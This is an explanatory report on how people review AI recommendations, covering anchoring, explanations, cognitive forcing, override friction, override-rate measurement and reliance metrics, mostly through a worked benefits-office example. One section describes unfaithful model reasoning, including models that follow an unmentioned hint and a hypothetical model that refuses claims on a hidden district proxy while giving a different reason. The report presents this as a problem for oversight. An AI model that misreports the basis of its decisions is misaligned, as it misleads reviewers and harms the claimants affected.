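The study scored evaluators' decisions against the expert panel's judgement. A panel's view of which ideas are promising is less certain than a biopsy result, so some of the evaluators' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements. But this uncertainty applied to evaluators both with and without the narrative, so it doesn't easily explain why the narrative group did worse.

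The earliest version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, separated objective criteria from subjective ones. Evaluators followed the model about equally often with and without a rationale on objective criteria, but 12 percentage points more often with one on subjective criteria. In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on recommendations to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override them, particularly when the model gave a rationale. Looking closely may have led them to doubt the model, or they may have looked closely because they already doubted it.

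### When checking costs less than redoing the task

A 2023 proposal by Vasconcelos and colleagues might reconcile these results. They suggested that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit of avoiding a mistake, and tested this by having people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check, but did little when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze.

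A simple version of the account says that a reviewer will check a recommendation only if

chance it is wrong × chance the check reveals the error × cost of missing the error > cost of checking

Suppose the claims officer thinks 5% of recommendations are wrong, and each error he misses adds two hours of work when the claimant appeals. Redoing a claim takes 30 minutes and reveals any error, but the expected saving is only six minutes (5% of 120), so he won't redo it. Opening a linked payslip takes one minute and reveals half of all errors, for an expected saving of three minutes, so he will open it. If the model gives only a narrative and he needs eight minutes to find the payslip in the file, he'll probably accept the recommendation without looking.

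Only the consequences for the reviewer matter in this calculation. A wrong refusal may leave a claimant without money for months, but the officer may never hear about it. This account suggests that an organisation can encourage checking by making it easier or by making missed errors matter more to the reviewer. It also implies that reviewers will check less as the model improves, even if each error does as much harm as before.

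Even when the reasoning is easy to check, the reviewer needs the knowledge to recognise an error. An officer who doesn't know that back pay belongs to earlier months could open the payslip, see a total above the limit and become more confident in the refusal.

Several results fit this account. Xu's lay participants could look at the skin mark but didn't know enough to judge whether an "irregular border" was a sign of cancer, so an explanation gave them a reason to agree that they had no good way to test. Lane's evaluators followed the rationale most on subjective criteria, where no document could prove it wrong.

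In literature screening, by contrast, the reviewer is an expert and the evidence is a short text on the same screen. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers used language models to help decide which papers belonged in a review. In one review, both human screeners missed a paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team that both models correctly recommended including. After reading the models' rationales, the researchers could return to the abstract and see what they had overlooked. This is one example, not a measured catch rate.

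Highlighted words can encourage overrides without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which a model read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when it highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. The gender highlights were a reason to suspect bias, but people couldn't tell from them whether a particular prediction was wrong.

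Other results fit this account less well. It seems to explain Spitzer's overall finding, because radiologists know enough to check a diagnosis and had the image in front of them. But it also predicts that step-by-step reasoning would raise the catch rate, and radiologists given plain output caught about as many errors as those given the reasoning. Nor does it clearly predict the poor results for the list, which was about as long as the step-by-step reasoning and went to equally qualified readers. Perhaps checking five diagnoses takes more effort than checking one, but the researchers didn't measure this.

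On this account, we would also expect Xu's physicians to benefit, because they knew more than the lay participants, but they showed no benefit. Their low unaided accuracy suggests that many lacked the specific knowledge for this task. The explanations also described image features that physicians could already see, so checking the explanations may have taken as much effort as making the diagnosis. Lane's results are also difficult to reconcile with the account, because experts and other evaluators responded similarly to the rationales. However, Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers, which may be a weak measure of who could spot a flawed argument.

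None of these three experiments separately varied how much effort checking took and how much the reviewer knew. The account is useful for designing a screen, but it is easy to fit to results after the fact.

### Long answers and model-guided checking

Checking a model's answer is especially difficult when the answer is long and the reviewer doesn't know the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban (an invented language with strict grammar). Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time in both experiments, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

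In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant benefit in the planned test.

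Reading both arguments did make people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis that wasn't planned in advance, it also made them more accurate when the model was wrong. By contrast, in Spitzer's list of diagnoses, the model ranked its preferred answer first. Showing an argument for each side may help because it gives the reviewer a case against the recommendation. But the accuracy result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

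The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer after the model first gave a wrong one. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer by asking several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working as models become more consistent, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

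The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without other AI systems. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the guidance suggested looking up the exact meaning of two verbs and marked these checks as high priority.

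The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer and let participants stop early or continue longer.

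The guidance also seems to have made people doubt correct answers more than wrong ones. People with guidance gained less confidence in GPT-4's correct answers than people without it, while both groups became similarly more confident in its wrong answers. Specialists who assessed the guidance thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might work better. However, a model that misinterprets a question may also suggest the wrong things to check.

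Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Paying them $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants treated support for any one claim as support for the whole answer. A long answer may contain nine true statements and one false step, and a reviewer who confirms several of the true ones can feel that they have checked it properly.

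A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing a model's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was too small to show that working alone is better, but its average suggests that checking the answer took about as much effort as finding it independently. The cost account predicts that an explanation will help little in that situation.

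### Reasoning that doesn't describe how the model decided

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it describes what led the model to its recommendation, and accurate if its claims about the case are true. Reasoning can be accurate without being faithful, and reviewers need to know which they are checking.

A language model generates both its recommendation and its reasoning as likely text, one piece at a time. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will report what influenced the recommendation. Lane and colleagues describe such reasoning as a plausible narrative that fits the model's output, and contrast it with methods that try to reveal the model's internal workings.

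The order of the recommendation and the reasoning also matters. If the recommendation comes first, the model writes reasons to support an answer it has already given. Spitzer and colleagues print an example of step-by-step output in which the diagnosis comes before the supporting findings. Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, but may still leave out something that affected the answer.

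Some systems use a separate model to explain the prediction. In Xu's experiments, a language model wrote reasons for an image classifier's predictions. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the language model matched the mole's shape, colour and border to the signs of melanoma. It rarely invented signs and more often applied real medical criteria to faint or ambiguous features, which made the explanation hard for a lay person to fault.

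Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the input that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a hint that one option is correct. Models often switch to that option and justify it without mentioning the hint. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer tend to mention such hints more often, but not reliably. Spitzer and colleagues note that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying how a model reasoned.

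Unfaithful reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the benefits model recommends refusal because it has learned that claims from a certain district usually fail, but its stated reason is that the claimant's earnings are too high. If her earnings are above the limit, the officer can confirm this from the payslips and the refusal is correct. But in the next claim from that district, the model may give another plausible reason for refusing someone who qualifies. An office that searches the stated reasoning for signs of discrimination won't find any, because the reasoning doesn't mention the district.

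### Checking only the reasoning

A reviewer who reads only the model's reasoning can catch only the errors that show up in it, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic mistake or a rule the reviewer knows is out of date. The reviewer can't tell from the reasoning alone that the model ignored a document, or that it misread a payslip and then described it confidently.

This limits the catch rate. Suppose that 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations have a visible flaw in their reasoning, and an officer catches 30 of them by noticing the flaw. Reading more carefully could raise that to 40 at most, because the reasoning for the other 60 looks sound. To catch those, he has to compare each recommendation with the file.

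Visible flaws in the reasoning are also an imperfect guide to whether the recommendation is wrong. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, even though every one came with a flawed explanation. They also followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with flawed explanations. Rejecting every recommendation with flawed reasoning would have caught all of the model's errors in that group but also overridden some correct diagnoses, so looking at the case again is a better response to a flaw.

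For reviewers who know the subject, the most promising screen therefore states the reason briefly and shows the evidence for it in full. The claims officer would see "March earnings exceed the limit" beside the whole payslip, including the line for back pay. A cropped image of the total would be quicker to check but would hide the mistake. The model also chooses which documents to cite, so the screen should list the others. If the claimant's employer had sent a letter explaining the extra payment, the officer would need to know that it was in the file.

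## When to show it and how much effort each choice should take

A claims officer with a payslip and a model's recommendation has to look at one of them first. Organisations can set the order in three main ways:

| Sequence | Anchoring | Time per case | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first, then confirm or change | The recommendation can affect how the reviewer reads the evidence | Usually shortest | The recommendation and the final decision |
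| Own judgement first, then the recommendation | The first judgement is independent, but the final one can still move towards wrong advice | Longer, because the reviewer decides twice | The first judgement, the recommendation and the final decision |
| Evidence first, recommendation on request | None unless the reviewer asks for the recommendation | Depends on how often the reviewer asks | The final decision, and whether and when the reviewer asked |

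Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little away from it. When the answer is a number, a simple ratio measures how far advice moves a person:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (recommendation − own estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees the software's estimate of 40% and revises hers to 30%. She has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.5, and the change takes her across the 25% threshold for sequencing. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the software's estimates slightly less weight than their own earlier ones. The software influenced them both when following it would have improved their estimates and when it would have made them worse, and its influence was stronger under time pressure.

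### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Public bodies usually show officials the recommendation first. In Catalonia, for example, a system called RisCanvi calculates an inmate's risk of reoffending, and prison officials see the result before they confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that imitated this process to test whether the order matters.

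In the first study, 150 lay people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants. A simulated AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating of the third defendant contradicted the statements. One group confirmed or modified the rating and then gave their own judgement, while the other group gave their own judgement first.

For the third defendant, 66% of people who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

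Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating (10 of 74 who judged first and 15 of 76 who didn't). Most mistakes were changes to "medium", a compromise between the statements and the AI's rating. A log would count these as overrides of a wrong recommendation, so the catch rates would be 86% and 80%, even though fewer than half of the decisions were right.

In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases with clearer statements, and the system was wrong about three of them. Again, people who judged first made better independent judgements but not better final ones. At the confirm-or-modify step, about 30% of people in each group correctly answered all three cases that the system got wrong. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first and use AI as a second opinion, and that someone else should settle any disagreement.

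A trial found no clear difference in doctors' overall scores between seeing a model's analysis before making their own assessment and seeing it afterwards. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to one order or the other and gave them GPT-4's analysis of a written case. Clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82% (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to 7.6 points). Those who saw it first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

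Participants took 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when the AI went first. This 9% difference was not statistically significant, but excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions raised it to 15% and made it significant. The extra time might be proportionally larger for decisions that normally take less than ten minutes.

This sequence also created a practical problem in the trial, because clinicians pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had told the system to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so. A model that has seen the reviewer's answer may simply agree with it. An organisation can prevent this by generating the recommendation first and hiding it until the reviewer has decided.

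### The first judgement as a baseline

A recorded first judgement shows what the reviewer would have done without the model. Everett and colleagues measured how clinicians performed without AI by scoring the answers one group gave before seeing the AI's analysis, which averaged 75%. They also compared scores for the final diagnosis and next steps case by case, and found that these rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after clinicians saw the analysis.

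The same record could help the benefits office. Suppose that, on 100 claims where the model is wrong, officers' first judgements are right on 70 but their final decisions are right on only 60. The model's advice has led to a net loss of ten correct decisions. If officers saw the recommendation first, the office would know only that they got 60 right, and couldn't tell whether they got the other 40 wrong because the claims were too difficult or because the advice misled them.

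The office still needs an answer key to identify the wrong recommendations, but it could ask officers for a first judgement on only a random tenth of claims. This would provide a baseline with much less work, as long as officers record their judgement before they know what the model recommends.

### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a first judgement is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors used cognitive forcing before AI, through checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with AI advice. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it.

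The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace, with the three forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
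| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that people's accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain on questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

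The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly. Across the experiment, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A satisfaction survey could therefore lead an organisation to choose the less safe design.

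On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoyed thinking hard improved significantly when the AI was wrong. That trait may also matter in professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who scored low on the trait.

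Another approach is to show only part of the explanation, so the person has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, where a person can check each step, withholding steps may remove useful evidence.

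*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models people who decide alone and consult the AI only when unsure. This saves time on easy cases, but it has a weakness as a confirmation step because someone who is confident and wrong never sees the recommendation that might have corrected them. Software could compare the two answers in the background and alert the reviewer only when they differ. The paper's calculations also apply anchoring only to people who see the recommendation before judging, but Agudo's participants still made worse decisions when they saw wrong advice after judging.

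### Intervening only when trust looks too high or too low

If reviewers need to slow down only on some cases, a system could try to identify those cases from the reviewer's trust in the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

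Doctors' trust in the AI predicted what they did on the next problem. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what people saw based on each person's last trust rating. The system gave a short argument for its answer if the rating was 4 or below, and one or two reasons the answer might be wrong if it was above 8. The effects below are for problems where the person initially disagreed with the AI and their trust was in the relevant range.

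| Intervention | Effect on the target problem | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting argument at low trust | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Reasons for doubt at high trust | Overreliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

Overreliance and underreliance combined also fell, so neither gain came from replacing one kind of mistake with the other. Using both interventions in the same session worked better than using either alone.

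Showing the same material on every problem was less effective and sometimes harmful. Always seeing supporting arguments made doctors less accurate, and always seeing reasons for doubt made lay people with high trust do worse when the AI was overconfident.

Delays had mixed results. In the science task, a ten-second pause after showing the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. This suggests that extra time alone may be enough for people who trust a model to reconsider, but that people who distrust it need a reason to do so.

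Using this method at work would be difficult. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a claims officer may never learn it. The researchers couldn't estimate trust accurately from people's behaviour, so an office would have to keep asking staff to rate their trust. The thresholds also don't depend on the model's accuracy. A trust rating of 9 was probably too high for these simulated systems, which were right 64–71% of the time, but it could be reasonable for a model that is right 99% of the time. An office would need to base its thresholds on its own model's error rate.

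### When overriding takes more work than accepting

Many systems let a reviewer accept with one click but require a written reason for an override. The extra work discourages overrides whether or not the recommendation is correct. A reviewer who weighs only their own costs will override if

chance it is wrong × cost of missing the error > chance it is right × cost of a false override + extra effort of overriding

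Suppose the claims officer loses two hours whenever he accepts a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one. If accepting and overriding take equal effort, he overrides whenever he thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If an override also requires a 30-minute written justification, he overrides only when he thinks the chance of an error is above 62.5%, so he accepts a refusal that he thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. The threshold rises by the same amount however often the model is right.

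The UK Home Office uses this design in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends immigration decisions and enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Training materials mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations.

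Lawyers quoted by Privacy International report that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without recording reasons, which leaves the people affected little to challenge. Privacy International has since complained to the UK regulator that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, as Computer Weekly reported. These documents show how the tool works, but not how many more recommendations officials would reject if accepting and rejecting took the same effort.

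RisCanvi also makes changes harder by requiring a second person to validate any modified score. Agudo and colleagues cite an analysis that found officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of inmates it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. The extra step may have discouraged disagreement, but the order of the screen or the officials' trust in the system may have done so too. The 18% figure doesn't prove that the other high-risk classifications were wrong, since a person can be at high risk and not reoffend.

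*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Half could mark a figure as wrong with one click, while the others also had to enter the correct value.

People who had to enter a value overrode fewer figures. They missed more errors but also made fewer false overrides, so overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and adjusting for participants' characteristics removed the difference. Some people may have discovered that the AI's figure was correct while looking for the right value. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

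Requiring a written reason can therefore help when reviewers override too readily. It might have made some of the endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study reconsider their false overrides. But it can also stop a reviewer from overriding when they correctly sense a problem and have no time to describe it. If missed errors cause much more harm than false overrides, an organisation should be reluctant to make overriding harder.

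*SimClinician* (2025) simulated clinicians in software and reported that one extra click raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. Its developers had programmed the effects of friction into the simulated clinicians, so the result reflects their assumptions and can't predict how much a click would affect a real doctor.

### Asking for evidence on both sides

An organisation can remove the imbalance by making an override as easy as an acceptance, or by requiring evidence for both. With the second option, an officer who accepts a refusal has to mark the line in the file that supports it, and an officer who rejects it has to mark the line that contradicts it. Another person can then check the evidence in the log, even for an acceptance.

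Requiring extra work on every claim takes much more time than requiring it only on overrides, because most recommendations are accepted. In the invented office with 895 acceptances and 105 overrides, an extra minute per override adds less than two hours in total, while an extra minute per claim adds almost 17 hours. The office could limit the requirement to decisions where wrongly accepting the recommendation would do the most harm, such as refusals.

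A related experiment suggests that the question people are asked matters more than the amount of work they have to do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could accept or reject the output. The questions covered the plan's hidden assumptions, what would happen if a key step changed, or both.

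Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two sets of questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, another case where users rated a less effective design higher.

The experiment did not require people to cite evidence, and a poorly designed requirement to do so could be easy to satisfy. If the screen has already highlighted the total on the March payslip, the officer can select it without noticing the back pay. Asking which period the payment covers would be better, because he has to read the payslip to answer. His answer also helps test the assumption behind the model's refusal.

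### Whether reviewers click through the extra steps too

An objection to all these designs is that reviewers will get used to them. Someone who has stopped reading recommendations can wait out a ten-second pause, paste the same justification into every override or cite the first line of every payslip. The extra step would then take time without improving decisions.

The experiments were too short to settle this. Buçinca's took 15 minutes on average, Everett's sessions lasted an hour, and Beck's participants checked ten tables. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people 30 problems, which allowed more repetition, but in only one session. They suggest that people may have paid less attention to reasons for doubt when these appeared every time, which would fit the objection. But those people also saw more arguments against correct answers, so they may have had good reason to discount them.

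Repetition could also make first judgements a less reliable baseline. An officer who knows he can change his answer a moment later may start entering "refuse" on every claim to reach the recommendation faster. His first judgements would become less accurate, and the model would appear to help him more than it does. The office can check for this by using the answer key to compare the accuracy of first judgements over time on claims of similar difficulty. It could also make the first judgement final on a small random share of claims, telling the officer which ones only after he has answered, so that a careless guess has consequences.

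## What an override rate can and cannot tell you

The override rate is the easiest measure of a confirmation step to collect, because the software already records every acceptance and every change. It adds useful and false overrides together. In terms of the model error rate (*p*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false-override rate (*f*),

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

An organisation that knows only the override rate can't work out the three numbers that determine it. Each row below describes 10,000 invented cases with an override rate of about 5%.

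| Workflow | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Error rate before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no false overrides (*p* = 10%, *c* = 50%, *f* = 0) | 500 of 1,000 | 0 | 10% → 5% |
| Strong model, many false overrides (*p* = 1%, *c* = 50%, *f* = 4.5%) | 50 of 100 | 446 of 9,900 | 1% → 5% |
| Overrides at random (*p* = 5%, *c* = 5%, *f* = 5%) | 25 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 5% → 9.5% |

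The weak and strong models end up with the same error rate after review, but review halves the weak model's errors and multiplies the strong model's by five.

The override rate is more useful once an organisation knows how often its model is wrong. Reviewers catch an error only when they override it, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers override 3% of its recommendations, they catch at most 30% of its errors. If they override 12%, at least one in six of those overrides must reject a correct recommendation.

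Checking only the overrides is enough to show whether more than half of them are right, and so whether review reduces errors. In the invented benefits office, 60 of the 105 overrides were right and 45 were wrong, for a net gain of 15 correct decisions. This check can't show how many of the model's errors the officers accepted.

### Very high and very low rates

Hospital software that warns prescribers about allergies, doses and drug interactions has some of the highest override rates. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some public-sector systems have very low rates. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights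 group. The 3.2% rate for RisCanvi, the system used in Catalan prisons, is also low.

The override rates alone can't show whether the doctors were careless about warnings or the officials were careless about people. In a 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues, outpatient prescribers overrode 78% of alerts about dosing for patients with poor kidney function and 77% of alerts about allergies. But when the researchers examined a sample of the overrides, they judged 12% of those for kidney alerts appropriate, compared with 92% of those for allergy alerts.

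The override rate also depends on the denominator. Prescribers in that study overrode 53% of alerts, but only about 8% of roughly two million medication orders triggered an alert. If the absence of an alert counts as a recommendation to go ahead, the override rate is about 4%. Profiling systems rate everyone, so 4% is the fairer figure to compare with their override rates.

### What to record for each case

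To find out what is behind its override rate, an organisation needs more than a log of clicks.

| Record | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The reviewer's answer before seeing the recommendation | Separating persuasion from agreement |
| Recommendation | The exact output and the model version | An error rate for each version |
| Reasoning shown | The text, highlights and documents on the screen | Comparing displays and tracing what misled a reviewer |
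| Final decision | The decision itself, not just "accepted" or "changed" | Seeing whether a caught error led to the right answer |
| Active review time | Time working on the case, without idle periods | Finding decisions too fast for the evidence to have been read |
| Later outcome | An appeal, test result or repayment, with its date | Checking the decision against events |

The office should save the reasoning as the reviewer saw it, since a language model may produce different reasoning for the same case the next time. It should also measure review time carefully, because a file left open during a break can look like a thorough review, while software that counts only mouse and keyboard activity will miss time spent reading.

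Asking for a first judgement on every case can change the behaviour the office is trying to measure. In an experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. People who had to decide before seeing the advice accepted more of the wrong advice than those who saw it immediately. This is another reason to collect first judgements on only a random share of cases and compare the final decisions in those cases with the final decisions in the rest.

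Surveys can't replace these records, because in the same experiment, people's reported trust in the system was only weakly related to how often they followed it.

### Measures built from the first judgement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported an agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and eight reported a switch rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right.

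Counting overreliance and underreliance does, but it gives the advice credit for decisions that people would have got right anyway. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that avoid this by using only cases where exactly one of the person and the AI starts out right. The formulas, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, are in words:

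relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected by following correct advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements that met wrong advice

Suppose the benefits office had recorded a first judgement on all 1,000 claims, and its officers never abandoned an answer that the model agreed with. The counts might look like this:

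| First judgement | Recommendation | Claims | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 780 | 780 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Relative AI reliance is 75 ÷ 120, or 62.5%. Relative self-reliance is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The catch rate is still 60%, because its denominator also includes the 20 claims that both the officer and the model got wrong.

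In 20 of the 40 accepted errors, the officer's first judgement was right, but the officer switched to the wrong answer after seeing the model's recommendation. A change to the screen might help with these. In the other 20, the officer had made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation, so training or better evidence is more likely to help.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting correct advice (relative AI reliance) than explanations based on features alone did. The same explanations made people worse at resisting wrong advice (relative self-reliance) than they were with no explanation.

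A single score that combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice in general, which raises the score when most of the advice is correct. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

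### Trusting the model too little, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow a model from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction explains how reviewers can seem to trust a model both too little and too much. Reviewers who do worse than the model alone seem to trust it too little, but in some experiments where this happened, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting the model's errors, which looks like too much trust.

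They define the reliance level as the share of cases in which the reviewer goes with the model, out of those where the reviewer's first judgement differed from the model's. The benefits office had 200 such disagreements. The model was right in 120 of them and the officer in 80. Officers went with the model in 95 of the 200, so their reliance level was 47.5%.

To judge whether that is too low, the office needs to know how well anyone could have done with the same information. Suppose 80 of the disagreements involved irregular earnings, and the officer's first judgement was right in 68 of them. The other 120 involved regular earnings, and the model was right in 108 of them. Someone who knew these rates would side with the officer when earnings were irregular and with the model when they were regular.

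| Way of settling the 200 disagreements | Times the model is followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 200 | 120 |
| What the officers did | 95 | 135 |
| Follow the model as often as the officers did, but in the best cases | 95 | 156 |
| Make the best use of both | 120 | 176 |

The best possible use of both would produce 56 more right decisions than always following the model, and the officers achieved 15 of these. They lost 20 of the 56 (36%) by following the model too rarely (176 − 156), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lost another 21 (38%) by following it on the wrong claims (156 − 135), which is called discrimination loss.

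The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling officers how accurate the model is overall might get them to follow it more often, but to reduce the discrimination loss, they need to know that the model handles irregular earnings badly. The distinction is similar to the one between sensitivity and threshold in signal detection theory.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and explanations did not improve their results. The original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

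In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even a perfect combination of their judgements would barely have beaten the AI alone. An organisation could run the same calculation on a trial batch before hiring people to check the model. If the best possible combination is hardly better than the model alone, redesigning the screen reviewers use won't make human checking worthwhile.

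The calculation depends on choosing the right clues. The office above sorted claims by regularity of earnings, but officers may know things this misses, in which case the true best result is higher than 176. Sorting claims too finely makes the estimate too high, because if every claim is its own category, the "best" decision-maker knows each answer in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The method can also weight mistakes by harm, so that a wrong refusal counts more than a wrong grant.

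### Getting an answer key

All these measures except the agreement, switch and reliance rates require an answer key. If a second reviewer provides it by deciding a random sample of cases, the office has to hide the first reviewer's decision and the model's output from them. It also has to remove indirect clues, such as highlighted passages, forms the model filled in, or a file note that repeats the model's conclusion.

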